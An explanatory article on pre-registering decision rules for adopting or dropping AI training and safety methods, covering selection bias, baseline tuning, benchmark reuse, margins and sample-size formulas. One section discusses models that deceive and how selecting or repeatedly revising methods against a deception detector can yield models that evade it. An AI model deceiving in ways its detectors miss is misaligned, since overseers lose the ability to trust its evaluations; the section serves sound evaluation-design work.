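# Pre-registered criteria for adopting or dropping experimental AI training and safety methods

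## What is a pre-registered decision rule for a training or safety method?

A pre-registered decision rule is a dated statement of which experimental results will lead a team to adopt a method, drop it or test it further. The team writes it before the results exist. In AI development, the method is usually a change to how a model learns. Developers try many such changes, some to make models more capable and some to make them safer, and must choose which to keep.

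Suppose a team has a new fine-tuning method that seems to reduce deception. Fine-tuning means training an already capable model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In early experiments, the fine-tuned model gave users fewer false answers when a false answer would have helped it finish its task. The team must decide whether to use the method on the next model, which begins training in a month.

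A training method is any procedure that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. An alignment method is a training method meant to make the model behave as its developers intend, for instance honestly. It can also change what the model is able to do, so the team has to track capability as well as deception. The baseline is the existing training method, which the team will keep using if it rejects the new one. A four-point fall in deception means four points below the baseline.

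To measure that fall, the team needs a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks scored the same way for every model. It also needs more than one training run, because runs that differ only in their training seed produce models with different scores, and one good score may be luck. The seed is a number that determines random choices such as the parameters' initial values and the order of the examples. Finally, the team needs a held-out test, which the people or systems developing the method neither see nor tune against. If the developers adjusted their method forty times while watching the same deception benchmark, a good score there may only show that they fitted the method to that benchmark.

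### Pre-registration and registered reports

Pre-registration means recording a study's hypotheses, measurements and analysis, with a date, before its results exist. In *Preregistering NLP Research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) describe it as specifying what one will do and what one expects to find. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) adds that researchers must then follow the plan as closely as possible and report any divergence.

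Pre-registration is meant to let other people judge how severe a test was. The textbook chapter *Preregistration and Transparency* defines a severe test as one likely to prove a prediction wrong when it is wrong and right when it is right. Pre-registration doesn't in itself make a study better. A team can still register a poor benchmark and a threshold that almost any method would clear, but readers can then see those choices.

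Medical researchers put the record in a public registry, while AI researchers often keep it in their own code repository. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), a study of when a reasoning model can safely stop early, states that "preregistered" there means the researchers fixed the protocol file and hashed it before the evaluation, with no outside registry involved. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a character. It can show that the file hasn't changed, but not when somebody wrote it, unless an outsider could see the hash at the time. Researchers already had this worry in 1966, when the psychologist Bakan, quoted in *Preregistration and Transparency*, passed on a colleague's suggestion that researchers mail themselves a letter so that the postmark would prove what they had decided.

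A registered report goes further, because reviewers accept or reject the protocol before anyone knows the results. PCI Registered Reports, a peer-review platform, does this in two stages. In the first, reviewers assess the question, the methods and how the researchers will interpret each possible outcome, and they give a good protocol "in-principle acceptance". In the second, they check that the data passed the agreed quality checks, that the researchers followed the procedure and that the evidence supports the conclusions. They may not reject a study because its results are disappointing. Many AI studies follow part of this process. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a randomised study of how language models turn written theories into code, had frozen criteria and full reporting, but no journal had accepted its protocol, and the researchers say nobody should call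 it a registered report.

### Decision rules, gates and kill criteria

A decision rule adds to the plan what the team will do in response to the results. It contains at least one threshold, a numerical value that separates one outcome from another. If later tests need more resources than earlier ones, the team may place a gate between them, a point where a method must meet a threshold to move on to the next test.

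*Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions* (2026) describes gates used in small runs of pretraining, the first and longest phase of a language model's training. The researchers screened configurations for five and ten minutes. Different machines ranked the configurations differently, so the researchers repeated the ten-minute test with a second seed before starting longer runs. Four configurations then went on to sixty-minute runs, and three of those to twelve hours. One finalist failed its frozen rule, which allowed a gap of at most 0.010 in every combination of machine and seed. It would have passed on the same data under a looser convention that allowed an average gap of 0.020, so a team that picked its convention after seeing the numbers could have reached either verdict.

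A kill criterion is a result that, by prior agreement, ends work on a method. A failed prediction doesn't have to end the work. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), a study of predicting when a model in training will acquire an ability, includes a "kill ledger" of everything that went wrong. Four of its entries are full kill criteria, including the finding that no forecaster worked within a 5% false-alarm limit on one group of algorithmic tasks. The researchers list the other entries as registered predictions that failed, and they used two of those failures to repair their main rule. A kill criterion can also apply to a claim. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), a study of when AI agents stop using their tools, the researchers promised to withdraw their claim about an intervention if the first hypothesis failed for two of three small models, but they did not have to withdraw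 it.

Several AI companies have policies that tie a model's release to its dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make weapons. The decision rules discussed here instead govern which methods a company uses to train a model.

### A hypothesis, a forecast and a decision

"Pre-registered" can describe different commitments. The team with the deception method could register a hypothesis that the method lowers deception. It could register a forecast of the specific number it expects to measure. Or it could register a decision rule, such as adopting the method if deception falls by at least four points and capability falls by less than one.

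Confirming the hypothesis may do little to settle whether the team should use the method. If deception falls by a third of a point and mathematics scores fall by five points, the method does lower deception, but the team would probably be wrong to use it.

Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, provides a good example of registered forecasts. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team registered an expected loss of 2.252 before a large run in spring 2026. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and the run's loss was below the forecast. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the registered forecast for the largest run in Marin's Delphi series was within 0.2% of the final loss. The team derived that forecast from smaller models with 300 times less compute than the run itself. Such accuracy is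 evidence that a team understands how its recipe behaves at scale, but it is not yet a reason to prefer that recipe to another, since a team can also accurately forecast the loss of a mediocre model.

To register a decision, a team must state in advance how much improvement is enough and how much damage is too much, but it doesn't need a theory of why the method works. Registered hypotheses and forecasts limit what researchers can later claim to have expected. Only a registered decision limits what they do after seeing the results.

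One study can register all of these. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), an experiment on networks of language models, registered a numerical prediction of 0.435 ± 0.03, then a table of what three rival hypotheses implied, then a rule for selecting the claims to test. The last is a decision rule, but it governs the study's own next step, not whether to adopt a method.

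### The parts of a complete rule

A complete rule for the deception method might read as follows. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidate | The new fine-tuning method, in one named version of the code, with its settings frozen |
| Baseline | The current fine-tuning method, with the same starting model and the same computing budget |
| Measures | Share of deceptive answers on a held-out test; average score on a named set of capability benchmarks |
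| Number of runs | Five seeds for each method |
| Threshold | Adopt if deception falls by at least four points and capability by less than one, averaged over seeds |
| If the method misses it | Drop it if capability falls by a point or more, or deception falls by less than two; otherwise repeat once with five new seeds, and drop it after a second miss |
| Who decides | A named colleague who did not develop the method |
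| Amendments | Dated additions, each made before the runs it affects, with the original text left in place |

The number of runs is easy to leave out and does a lot of the work. Forde and Paganini (2019), in *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, suggest a simple model of what an experiment on a new method measures:

observed performance = baseline performance + μ × expected improvement

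A μ of 1 means the method works as well as its developers expected, and a μ of 0 means it has no effect. The starting values, the dataset and the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) all add variation to both terms on the right. When this variation is large and the runs are few, the data fit μ = 0 about as well as μ = 1. Forde and Paganini think it plausible that a significant share of the papers claiming record performance relied on experiments that could not have detected the claimed improvement. The threshold must therefore account for how much scores vary from seed to seed.

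Combining the measures also leaves room for choice. A capability loss of "less than one point" could apply to an average over benchmarks or to each of them, and an average can hide a large loss on the hardest one. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, every combination of model, benchmark and seed counted equally, so a method could not pass by doing well on only one easier set of mathematics problems. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* is stricter, because its first hypothesis would count as supported only if all 27 criteria passed under two separate analyses.

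Results often fall between success and failure, and a rule with only two outcomes leaves those cases to the researchers' discretion. The rule in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) has three outcomes. A "pass" and a "clean negative" both require that the experiment worked. Any other result is a "cap", for which the researchers must name the obstacle and what would remove it. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which reproduces a model that predicts a robot's movements, includes the verdict "cannot be settled at this budget", which deserves wider use.

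Researchers often apply their own decision rules, but they can narrow their discretion by automating the verdict. Before running the main experiments for *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics*, the team published the program that would compare the results with the registered ranges. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* lists how far each rule preceded its data, and one rule came only two minutes before, which gave nobody else time to object.

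Researchers nearly always encounter something they did not foresee when they wrote their plan. The *Information Limits* team amended its protocol three times, once because a model's provider rejected a setting the protocol relied on, and published each amendment before the runs it governed. PCI Registered Reports has researchers consult the person handling their review about any changes before data collection ends. A small change can go ahead, but a substantial one sends the protocol back to the first stage. Some amendments make a test more severe. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, a comparison based on coin flips would almost never have triggered the behaviour under study, so the researchers replaced it with one matched to each model.

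### From clinical trials to machine learning

Pre-registration began in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration has promoted trial registries since 1997, at first mainly to help patients find trials to join. According to *Preregistration and Transparency*, the use of registries to counter biased reporting grew from 2000 onwards, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors now requires registration by the time the first patient enrols. In 2015, Kaplan and Irvin compared trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease from before and after registration became a requirement. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 had a statistically significant result, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones. The drop is large, though other changes in trials over the same years may have contributed to it.

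Psychologists adopted pre-registration after the field's replication failures of the early 2010s. Two habits drew most of the blame. P-hacking is running many analyses on the same data until one reaches statistical significance. Hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing, is presenting an idea that came from the data as if it had come first. The usual example is a 2011 paper in which Daryl Bem reported that people could sense the future position of a picture. He had tested five kinds of picture and found the effect for erotic ones, with a p-value of 0.013. A correction for five tests would have required 0.01, and without a dated record, readers could not know whether he had predicted the effect for that category or noticed it in the results. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists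 in which 67% admitted to selective reporting and 54% to HARKing.

Bell and Kampman find the same habits in machine learning, where a researcher can try several ideas on a benchmark and publish the one that scored best. They also report a dispute over whether pre-registration suits this kind of work, because much of method development is a search through settings that nobody can predict. They propose registering how the search will proceed, or exploring freely first and keeping that work separate from the confirming test. Hofman and colleagues later offered a two-part template in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023).

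Machine learning first tried pre-registration on a small scale, at a computer-vision workshop in 2019. That year, Forde and Paganini backed a workshop modelled on registered reports, citing a study of 127 such reports in biomedicine and psychology, 61% of which had negative results. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted a full pilot in December 2020. The pilot's organisers argued in NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment* that rewarding researchers for beating the best existing score keeps failures from being published, so other groups waste effort repeating them. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* contains 23 papers from the pilot.

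The 2021 workshop followed the same plan, as described on its website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*. In September, researchers submitted proposals of up to five pages, with an experimental protocol and no results. *The pre-registration workshop*, by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, explains that reviewers judged the argument and the design because there were no scores to compare. The website lists ten accepted proposals. Researchers had until the following May to run the experiments and submit a full paper, and a second review checked only that they had made a good-faith attempt to carry out the plan. Other sciences call this format a registered report. Acceptance gave researchers a route to publication whatever they found, but it did not determine whether anyone would use the method.

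## Why do developers who can see the results pick methods that later disappoint?

A developer is unblinded if they know the tests, the running results or which model is which while still making choices about the method. Developers are ordinarily unblinded, because they train a model, look at the score, change something and train again. The methods they choose this way tend to do worse later than they did when chosen, even when everyone involved is careful and honest. This happens for different reasons, and a registered rule removes some of them much more easily than others.

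### Picking the best of many noisy trials

Suppose the team with the deception problem has twenty candidate methods instead of one, and none has any effect. The team will still measure a gain or a loss for each, because scores vary with the training seed and the questions that happen to be in the benchmark. If this measurement error has a standard deviation of one point, about two thirds of the measured effects will fall within a point of zero.

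If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of twenty independent draws lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning method will therefore look about 1.9 points better than the average, and all of that is error. A significance test helps less than one might hope. At the 5% level it passes a useless method one time in twenty, so the chance that it passes at least one of the twenty is

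1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A fixed threshold has the same weakness. Suppose a method must reduce deception by at least four points, and the standard error is two points. A single useless method would pass about 2% of the time, but at least one of twenty would pass about 37% of the time. Someone who sees only the winner can't tell whether it was the only method tested or one of twenty, so the record should include the number of candidates.

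Usually some of the methods do work. The winner is then still the team's best bet, but its measured gain is too high on average, and the team should shrink it:

expected true gain = observed gain × V(true) / (V(true) + V(error))

Here V(true) is the variance of the true effects across methods and V(error) is the variance of the measurement errors. Both the effects and the errors are centred on zero. If the two variances are equal, an observed gain of three points implies an expected true gain of 1.5. If the true effects have half the standard deviation of the errors, the expected true gain is only 0.6. The second case is probably more realistic for a mature training recipe, because its developers found the large improvements long ago. The number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula, but a longer list produces a larger observed gain at the top, and so a larger gap between that gain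 and the expected true one. Extra seeds reduce V(error) but use more compute, and the team has to weigh this when it sets its threshold.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) shows how measurement error alone can produce a gap between two scores. The paper studies Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In March 2025 the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The uncertainty on each score was about 20 points either way, so the gap is unsurprising. But a developer who believed that the copies came from two different training methods would have had a reason to keep the method that scored 17 points higher.

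### Tuning the new method harder than the baseline

Every training method has hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose before training. The learning rate, for example, sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. Developers may spend weeks tuning their own method but copy the baseline's settings from an old paper. The comparison then measures the effect of the extra tuning as well as the method. Repeating the comparison with more random seeds doesn't help, because the badly tuned baseline loses every time.

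The most thorough evidence concerns optimisers. AdamW has long been the standard optimiser for pretraining, and researchers have claimed in a series of papers that their alternatives are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten alternatives against AdamW and tuned all eleven by the same procedure. They trained models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of text, which is about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter.

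The tuning had three phases:

1. For each optimiser, the researchers varied one hyperparameter at a time and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until nothing improved, in six combinations of model size and data.
2. They found which hyperparameters needed different values at different scales, and tuned only those in six further combinations.
3. They fitted a formula to the twelve sets of best values and used it to predict good settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models, where a full search for every optimiser would have cost too much.

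They defined speed-up as the amount of text AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimiser needed. These are the claims and what was left of them:

| Optimiser | Claimed speed-up | Found, 130 to 520 million parameters | Found, 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2× | No significant speed-up | Not tested |
| MARS | 2× | Under 1.2× on average | Not tested |
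| Cautious AdamW | 2× | Under 1.2× on average | Not tested |
| Muon | 1.3× to 2× | About 1.3×, at most 1.4× | About 1.1× |
| Soap | 1.4× | 1.2× to 1.3× at 300 and 520 million | About 1.1× |

Much of the missing speed-up had come from poorly tuned baselines. Many of the earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 model. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, AdamW became up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, a gain as large as the one usually claimed for newer optimizers. Soap's developers were among the few who had searched for good baseline settings independently, and their claim came closest to what the study found. At 1.2 billion parameters, the remaining advantage didn't show up in benchmark scores. With the most training data, Muon averaged 66.98 across ten benchmarks and AdamW averaged 67.15.

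A slightly wrong learning rate for the baseline can make a rival method look much faster, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If loss is proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute, a small relative change in loss corresponds to a relative change in compute 1/α times as large. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, cite estimates of α as low as 0.05. With that value, a baseline whose loss is 2% too high makes the rival appear to save 40% of the compute.

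Developers who watch the runs may also keep the wrong method if they stop a comparison halfway because the winner seems obvious. They normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimisers can cross several times as the rate falls.

Researchers still dispute whether the advantage shrinks with model size. Qiu and colleagues found that Muon, Soap and a third optimiser, Shampoo, stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, provided that the settings changed with model size according to rules they derived. With the wrong rules, the speed-up soon vanished. So the earlier study may have undertuned the new methods at its largest size, in which case uneven tuning would have favoured the baseline this time. Its researchers had used a full search to check their predicted settings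 at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW.

Some of the same researchers have since proposed a remedy, which is to hold the overall size of each weight matrix and each update constant. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) again put ordinary Muon about 10% ahead of AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, but report a gain of 20 to 30% with this change. On a model with 8 billion parameters, the change beat AdamW by 0.04 in loss. They chose the settings of both runs in that comparison by hand, so the result calls for the same caution that the first study showed was needed with other people's results.

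Equal tuning isn't neutral either, since somebody has to choose the size of the budget. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 candidate settings for each optimiser on each of four small tasks, then examined what would happen with fewer. With a single setting drawn at random, Muon's result was on average 13.7% worse than the best in its pool, and AdamW's was 7.5% worse. With ten settings, both shortfalls were below 1%. A small, equal budget would therefore have favoured AdamW.

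The result also depended on which resource was held equal. Muon did better on all four tasks when both methods trained on the same amount of data. But its updates took longer to compute, so AdamW did better on both language models, by about 3% and 7%, when both had the same training time. Akhtar and colleagues used a single processor and language models of at most 34 million parameters, so their timings are weak evidence about large runs. Even so, a decision rule has to specify the resource that both methods get in equal amounts.

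A method that beat a well-tuned baseline can still disappoint if the team chose it on a measure other than the one the team cares about. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon and AdamW after fine-tuning. Once there was enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW did better, and in larger models this happened at a lower ratio of data to parameters. A team that fine-tunes every model it releases could easily choose the wrong optimiser if it judged them by pretraining loss.

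### Reusing a test set

In the example of the twenty useless methods, the team listed all of them before seeing any scores. More often, developers use one version's score to decide what to try next, which can lead to adaptive overfitting. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each change a developer makes flips a few of the model's answers at random. If the developer keeps only the changes that raise the score, the model gets no better, but its score climbs steadily because lucky answers carry over from one version to the next.

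According to statistical theory, errors in test scores can grow much faster when developers use earlier scores to design later versions. Let n be the number of test items and k the number of versions. If the developer fixes all k versions beforehand, the largest error among their scores grows roughly as √(log k / n). If each version may depend on earlier scores, the largest error can grow as √(k / n). Going from 40 versions to 4,000 on the same number of test items multiplies the error by about 1.5 in the first case and by as much as 10 in the second.

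Dwork, Feldman, Hardt and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, proposed an algorithm that limits the damage from reusing held-out data. The developer can access the held-out data only through the algorithm, which computes each score on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two scores nearly agree, it returns the training score, from which the developer learns almost nothing about the held-out items. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, which it will do only a limited number of times. In one simulation, the labels were random, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. A developer who reused an ordinary held-out set got a reported accuracy above 60%, while the algorithm kept it near 50%.

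Researchers then looked for the same effect in real benchmarks and mostly did not find it. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested models on new test sets for two long-used image benchmarks, built by following the original collection procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other. But the models kept nearly the same order, and a gain on the old test came with a somewhat larger gain on the new one. If adaptive overfitting had been strong, the newest and most heavily tuned models would have lost the most accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, in which entrants see one score while they work and a hidden test decides the result. It found little sign of substantial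 overfitting.

These results are reassuring, because a choice between methods depends more on their ranking than on their exact scores. The experiment by Akhtar and colleagues is consistent with them. The researchers chose settings on validation data, froze everything, and then used the official test once. Muon had the lower loss in all 20 pairs of runs. This was an easy case, however, because the average differences were 5 to 26% and the search was short.

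Language models' test results are harder to interpret because the models can learn the test questions from their training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote new problems in the style of a popular mathematics benchmark. Some model families did clearly worse on the new problems, while the strongest models did about as well as on the original benchmark.

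This can happen even on Chatbot Arena, where users keep writing new prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. They also fine-tuned one base model three times, with Arena conversations making up none, 30% or 70% of the examples, and had another language model judge the results on a set of difficult Arena prompts. As the share of Arena data rose, the win rate against a fixed opponent more than doubled, from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%).

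That experiment involves training on material that resembles the test, which optimizes for the test far more strongly than choosing between finished models does. The evidence suggests that a heavily used benchmark can still rank broadly similar methods, but becomes unreliable when one of them brings the training data closer to the test. Alignment methods are exposed to this problem because a method that fine-tunes a model on examples of honest answers may well use examples that resemble the deception benchmark.

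### Reporting only the best score

A developer who tries 27 variants and keeps the best can allow for that when judging the score, but nobody else can if the other 26 stay private. According to Singh and colleagues, Chatbot Arena let some companies test many variants in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta, in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories.

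The size of the advantage is harder to establish. The researchers could not see the scores of Meta's variants, so they relied on simulations and a small experiment. The simulation results are inconsistent: the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one passage, and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. In the experiment, they submitted two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may be real, since the versions did differ, so a company that picks the higher-scoring version may be publishing a better model. The published score is still too high on average, as the identical copies show. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

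The same thing can happen inside a company when the person who decides about a method sees only its developers' best run. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to a fixed number of variants at a time, such as three. Some developers already publish their failures. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, for example, lists several changes to its training data with the verdict "No major improvement compared to control."

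### Selecting with a misalignment detector

A misalignment detector is a test meant to reveal whether a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It might be a set of situations that tempt the model to deceive, or a program that looks for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. Safety researchers often warn against training on a detector's output. The team with twenty methods wants to do something milder. It would train a model with each method, run the detector on the results, and keep a method whose model passes. Is this safer than training on the detector's output?

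Using a deception detector only to select among methods is much less likely to produce a model that evades it than training against the detector. When a team trains against a detector, every update pushes the parameters towards whatever lowers its score. The model can lower the score by ceasing to deceive or by deceiving in ways the detector misses, and training rewards both equally. When the team only selects, the score isn't used to update the parameters, so a model that evades the detector does so by accident. Selection also applies far less pressure. Choosing one method out of twenty passes at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information from the detector to the final model, whereas a training run can consist of many thousands of updates.

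Selection still weakens the detector, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the detector catches 90% of deceptive models and correctly clears 90% of honest ones. If half of the team's methods produce deceptive models, a model that passes has a 10% chance of being deceptive. If 95% of the methods do, that chance rises to 68%. If none of the methods works, a team that tries all twenty has an 88% chance of finding at least one that passes (1 − 0.9²⁰), and a team that keeps trying new ones will eventually get a pass.

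This arithmetic assumes that the detector's misses are independent, which is optimistic. A method that trains on conversations like those in the detector's tests may make a model honest only in those conversations. Every seed would then pass, and repeating the test would only make the team more confident in a wrong result. If the developers also revise their methods after every failure, they gradually optimize against the detector, and after enough rounds selecting methods with it differs little from training against it. The detector still provides real evidence for choosing a method, but these problems are a reason to keep a second detector, preferably of a different kind, unused until the final decision.

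### What registration fixes and what needs blinding

Pre-registration deals well with noisy trials and selective reporting. The team lists its candidate methods, sets a threshold that accounts for how many there are, and commits to rerunning the winner with new seeds. The new runs played no part in choosing the winner, so selection doesn't bias their results. If all twenty methods are useless, the winner's expected gain in the second round is zero instead of 1.9 points. If the list is public, an outsider can compare it with the published results and see what is missing.

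Registration can only partly prevent unequal tuning. A team that registers its search, as Bell and Kampman propose, can fix the range of hyperparameters in advance. They also recommend a "multiverse" analysis, which reports the result under every reasonable choice of settings, so that readers can see whether a method wins only under favourable ones. A team can register the same range and budget for the baseline, but equal attention is harder to register. A developer who knows which run is the new method will investigate when that run goes wrong, and may simply record the bad score when the baseline goes wrong. Blinding, which means keeping the person who tunes the runs from knowing which method is new, would remove this temptation, and an automated search would remove much of it.

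Registration by itself does little to protect against test reuse. A team could spend a year fitting its method to a benchmark and then, in good faith, register that same benchmark as the deciding test. The only protection is to keep the developers from seeing the deciding test and its scores while they can still change the method. The same applies to the detector used for the final decision.

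## How is a threshold for adopting or dropping a method chosen?

Once the team has a deciding test that its developers can't see, it must choose what result is good enough. The threshold should require an effect large enough to matter, and the experiment must be big enough to distinguish that effect from noise.

The team with the method for reducing deception can start from its baseline. Models trained with the current method answer deceptively in 12% of test cases and get 80% of capability questions right. The team wants the new method to cut deceptive answers to 8%, and will accept a drop of at most one percentage point on the capability questions.

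### The smallest effect worth having

The smallest effect worth having is the smallest improvement that would justify changing methods. It depends on how people will use the model, so a team can't determine it from statistics alone. If the model will face a million situations in which a false answer would help it, lowering the rate of deceptive answers by four percentage points prevents 40,000 of them. Lowering it by half a point prevents 5,000, which may not justify the extra computing and the work of maintaining another dataset. The non-inferiority margin is the largest loss the team will accept on another measure, and choosing it requires the same kind of reasoning about what users would lose.

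Researchers often give weaker reasons for their margins. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) treats differences under five points as negligible within one group of eight models, because that group is 30 to 48 points away from another group. The paper also gives results for margins of three and seven points, so readers can see whether the verdict depends on the margin. But a loss can do harm even if it is small compared with some other difference.

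Many developers state no margin. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Amogh Singh (2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model, whose parameters are stored less precisely to make it cheaper to run, performs as well as the original. None of the 16 sources had stated beforehand how large a difference would count as negligible. Ten gave only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave the result they had measured, but a model can't fail a margin taken from its own result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also derives margins from its data, but uses them only to record which effects the data rule out.

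### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

The team needs a different statistical test for each measure. For deception, it needs a superiority test, which starts from the assumption that the two methods are equally good. The new method passes if the data would be improbable under that assumption.

To assess capability, the team needs a non-inferiority test, which starts from the assumption that the new method loses one point or more. The method passes only if the data make such a loss improbable. To check this, the team calculates a confidence interval for the loss, which is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The whole interval must lie below one point.

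An equivalence test checks whether a difference falls between two limits, one above zero and one below. The usual procedure, called TOST for "two one-sided tests", tests the difference against each limit separately. The team might use an equivalence test to check that a cheaper version of its method gives about the same deception rate as the full version.

A superiority test that finds no significant harm does not show that a method is harmless, though developers often report it that way. Suppose the team measures capability on 500 questions per model and finds a loss of three points, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of two points to a loss of eight. The loss is not significant, but it could be as large as eight points, which is eight times what the team would accept. With fewer questions, the test would be even less likely to find a significant harm.

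Comparisons between compressed models and their originals should often be judged inconclusive. Singh collected 1,707 such public comparisons. In 69% of the older ones and 78% of the newer ones, the data neither showed a significant difference nor established that the models were within two points of each other. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which tests whether cheaper models can match more expensive ones, shows how to report such a result. It set a margin of five points in advance and found one cheaper system equivalent to GPT-5.2. The same system was equivalent to Claude Opus 4.6 only with a margin of seven points, so the paper claims near-parity rather than a match.

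### Measuring the noise

Scores vary because a benchmark includes only some of the possible questions, a model can answer the same question differently each time, and retraining with a new seed produces a different model. The team has to estimate all of this variation before setting a threshold. It can do so using only the baseline, without seeing any results from the new method.

Repeating a test on the same questions doesn't show how much the score depends on which questions were chosen. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right and never change their answers. Repeating the test would give the same scores, but each model's score would typically change by about five points on another 100 questions of the same kind.

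Giving both models the same questions removes much of this noise, because a hard question is usually hard for both. Having each model answer each question several times reduces the noise in the answers. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a difference between two typical models must reach about 11 points to be significant if the analysis ignores the pairing. Accounting for the pairing lowers this to 8 points, and adding repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

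Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Once he allowed for questions sharing a passage, the standard error was three times the usual estimate. The deception team would have the same problem if its cases were ten variants each of a hundred scenarios. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A team that relied on such figures would need roughly three to six times as many items as it had planned. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles pairing, related questions and corrections for multiple tests.

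### How many test items?

The team next chooses acceptable rates of false adoption (adopting a method that doesn't work or does too much harm) and false rejection (turning down a method worth having). The convention is a 5% significance level and 80% power, where power is the probability of detecting an effect of the chosen size if it is real. The team can start from these values, but they suit some decisions badly.

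For two proportions p₁ and p₂, the number of test cases each model needs is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two z values come from the normal distribution and represent the accepted error rates: 1.96 for a two-sided 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power. (Miller gives a more general formula that covers paired questions and repeated answers.) For a fall in deception from 12% to 8%,

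n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1056 + 0.0736) / 0.04² ≈ 880

A fall from 12% to 10% would take about 3,800 cases per model, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample.

With 880 cases, a measured fall of 2.8 points is enough for significance. The team accepts 2.8 even though it wants a true fall of four, because a rule requiring a measured fall of four would reject a method with a true effect of exactly four points half the time.

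Capability needs far more items because the margin is so small. The non-inferiority test is one-sided, so its first z value is 1.645. If both methods truly score 80% and the margin is one point,

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01² ≈ 19,800

If both models answer the same items, only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. The share of such items replaces 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 in the formula. With disagreement on 10% of items, the team needs

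n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.01² ≈ 6,200

The disagreement rate depends on the benchmark and the models, so the team should measure it in a pilot. In Singh's collection, the median was 12%. It was 14% on MMLU but under 5% on GPQA, a harder set of science questions, so a harder benchmark doesn't necessarily need more items. Fine-tuning may well change more answers than compression does. At 20% disagreement, the team would need 12,400 items.

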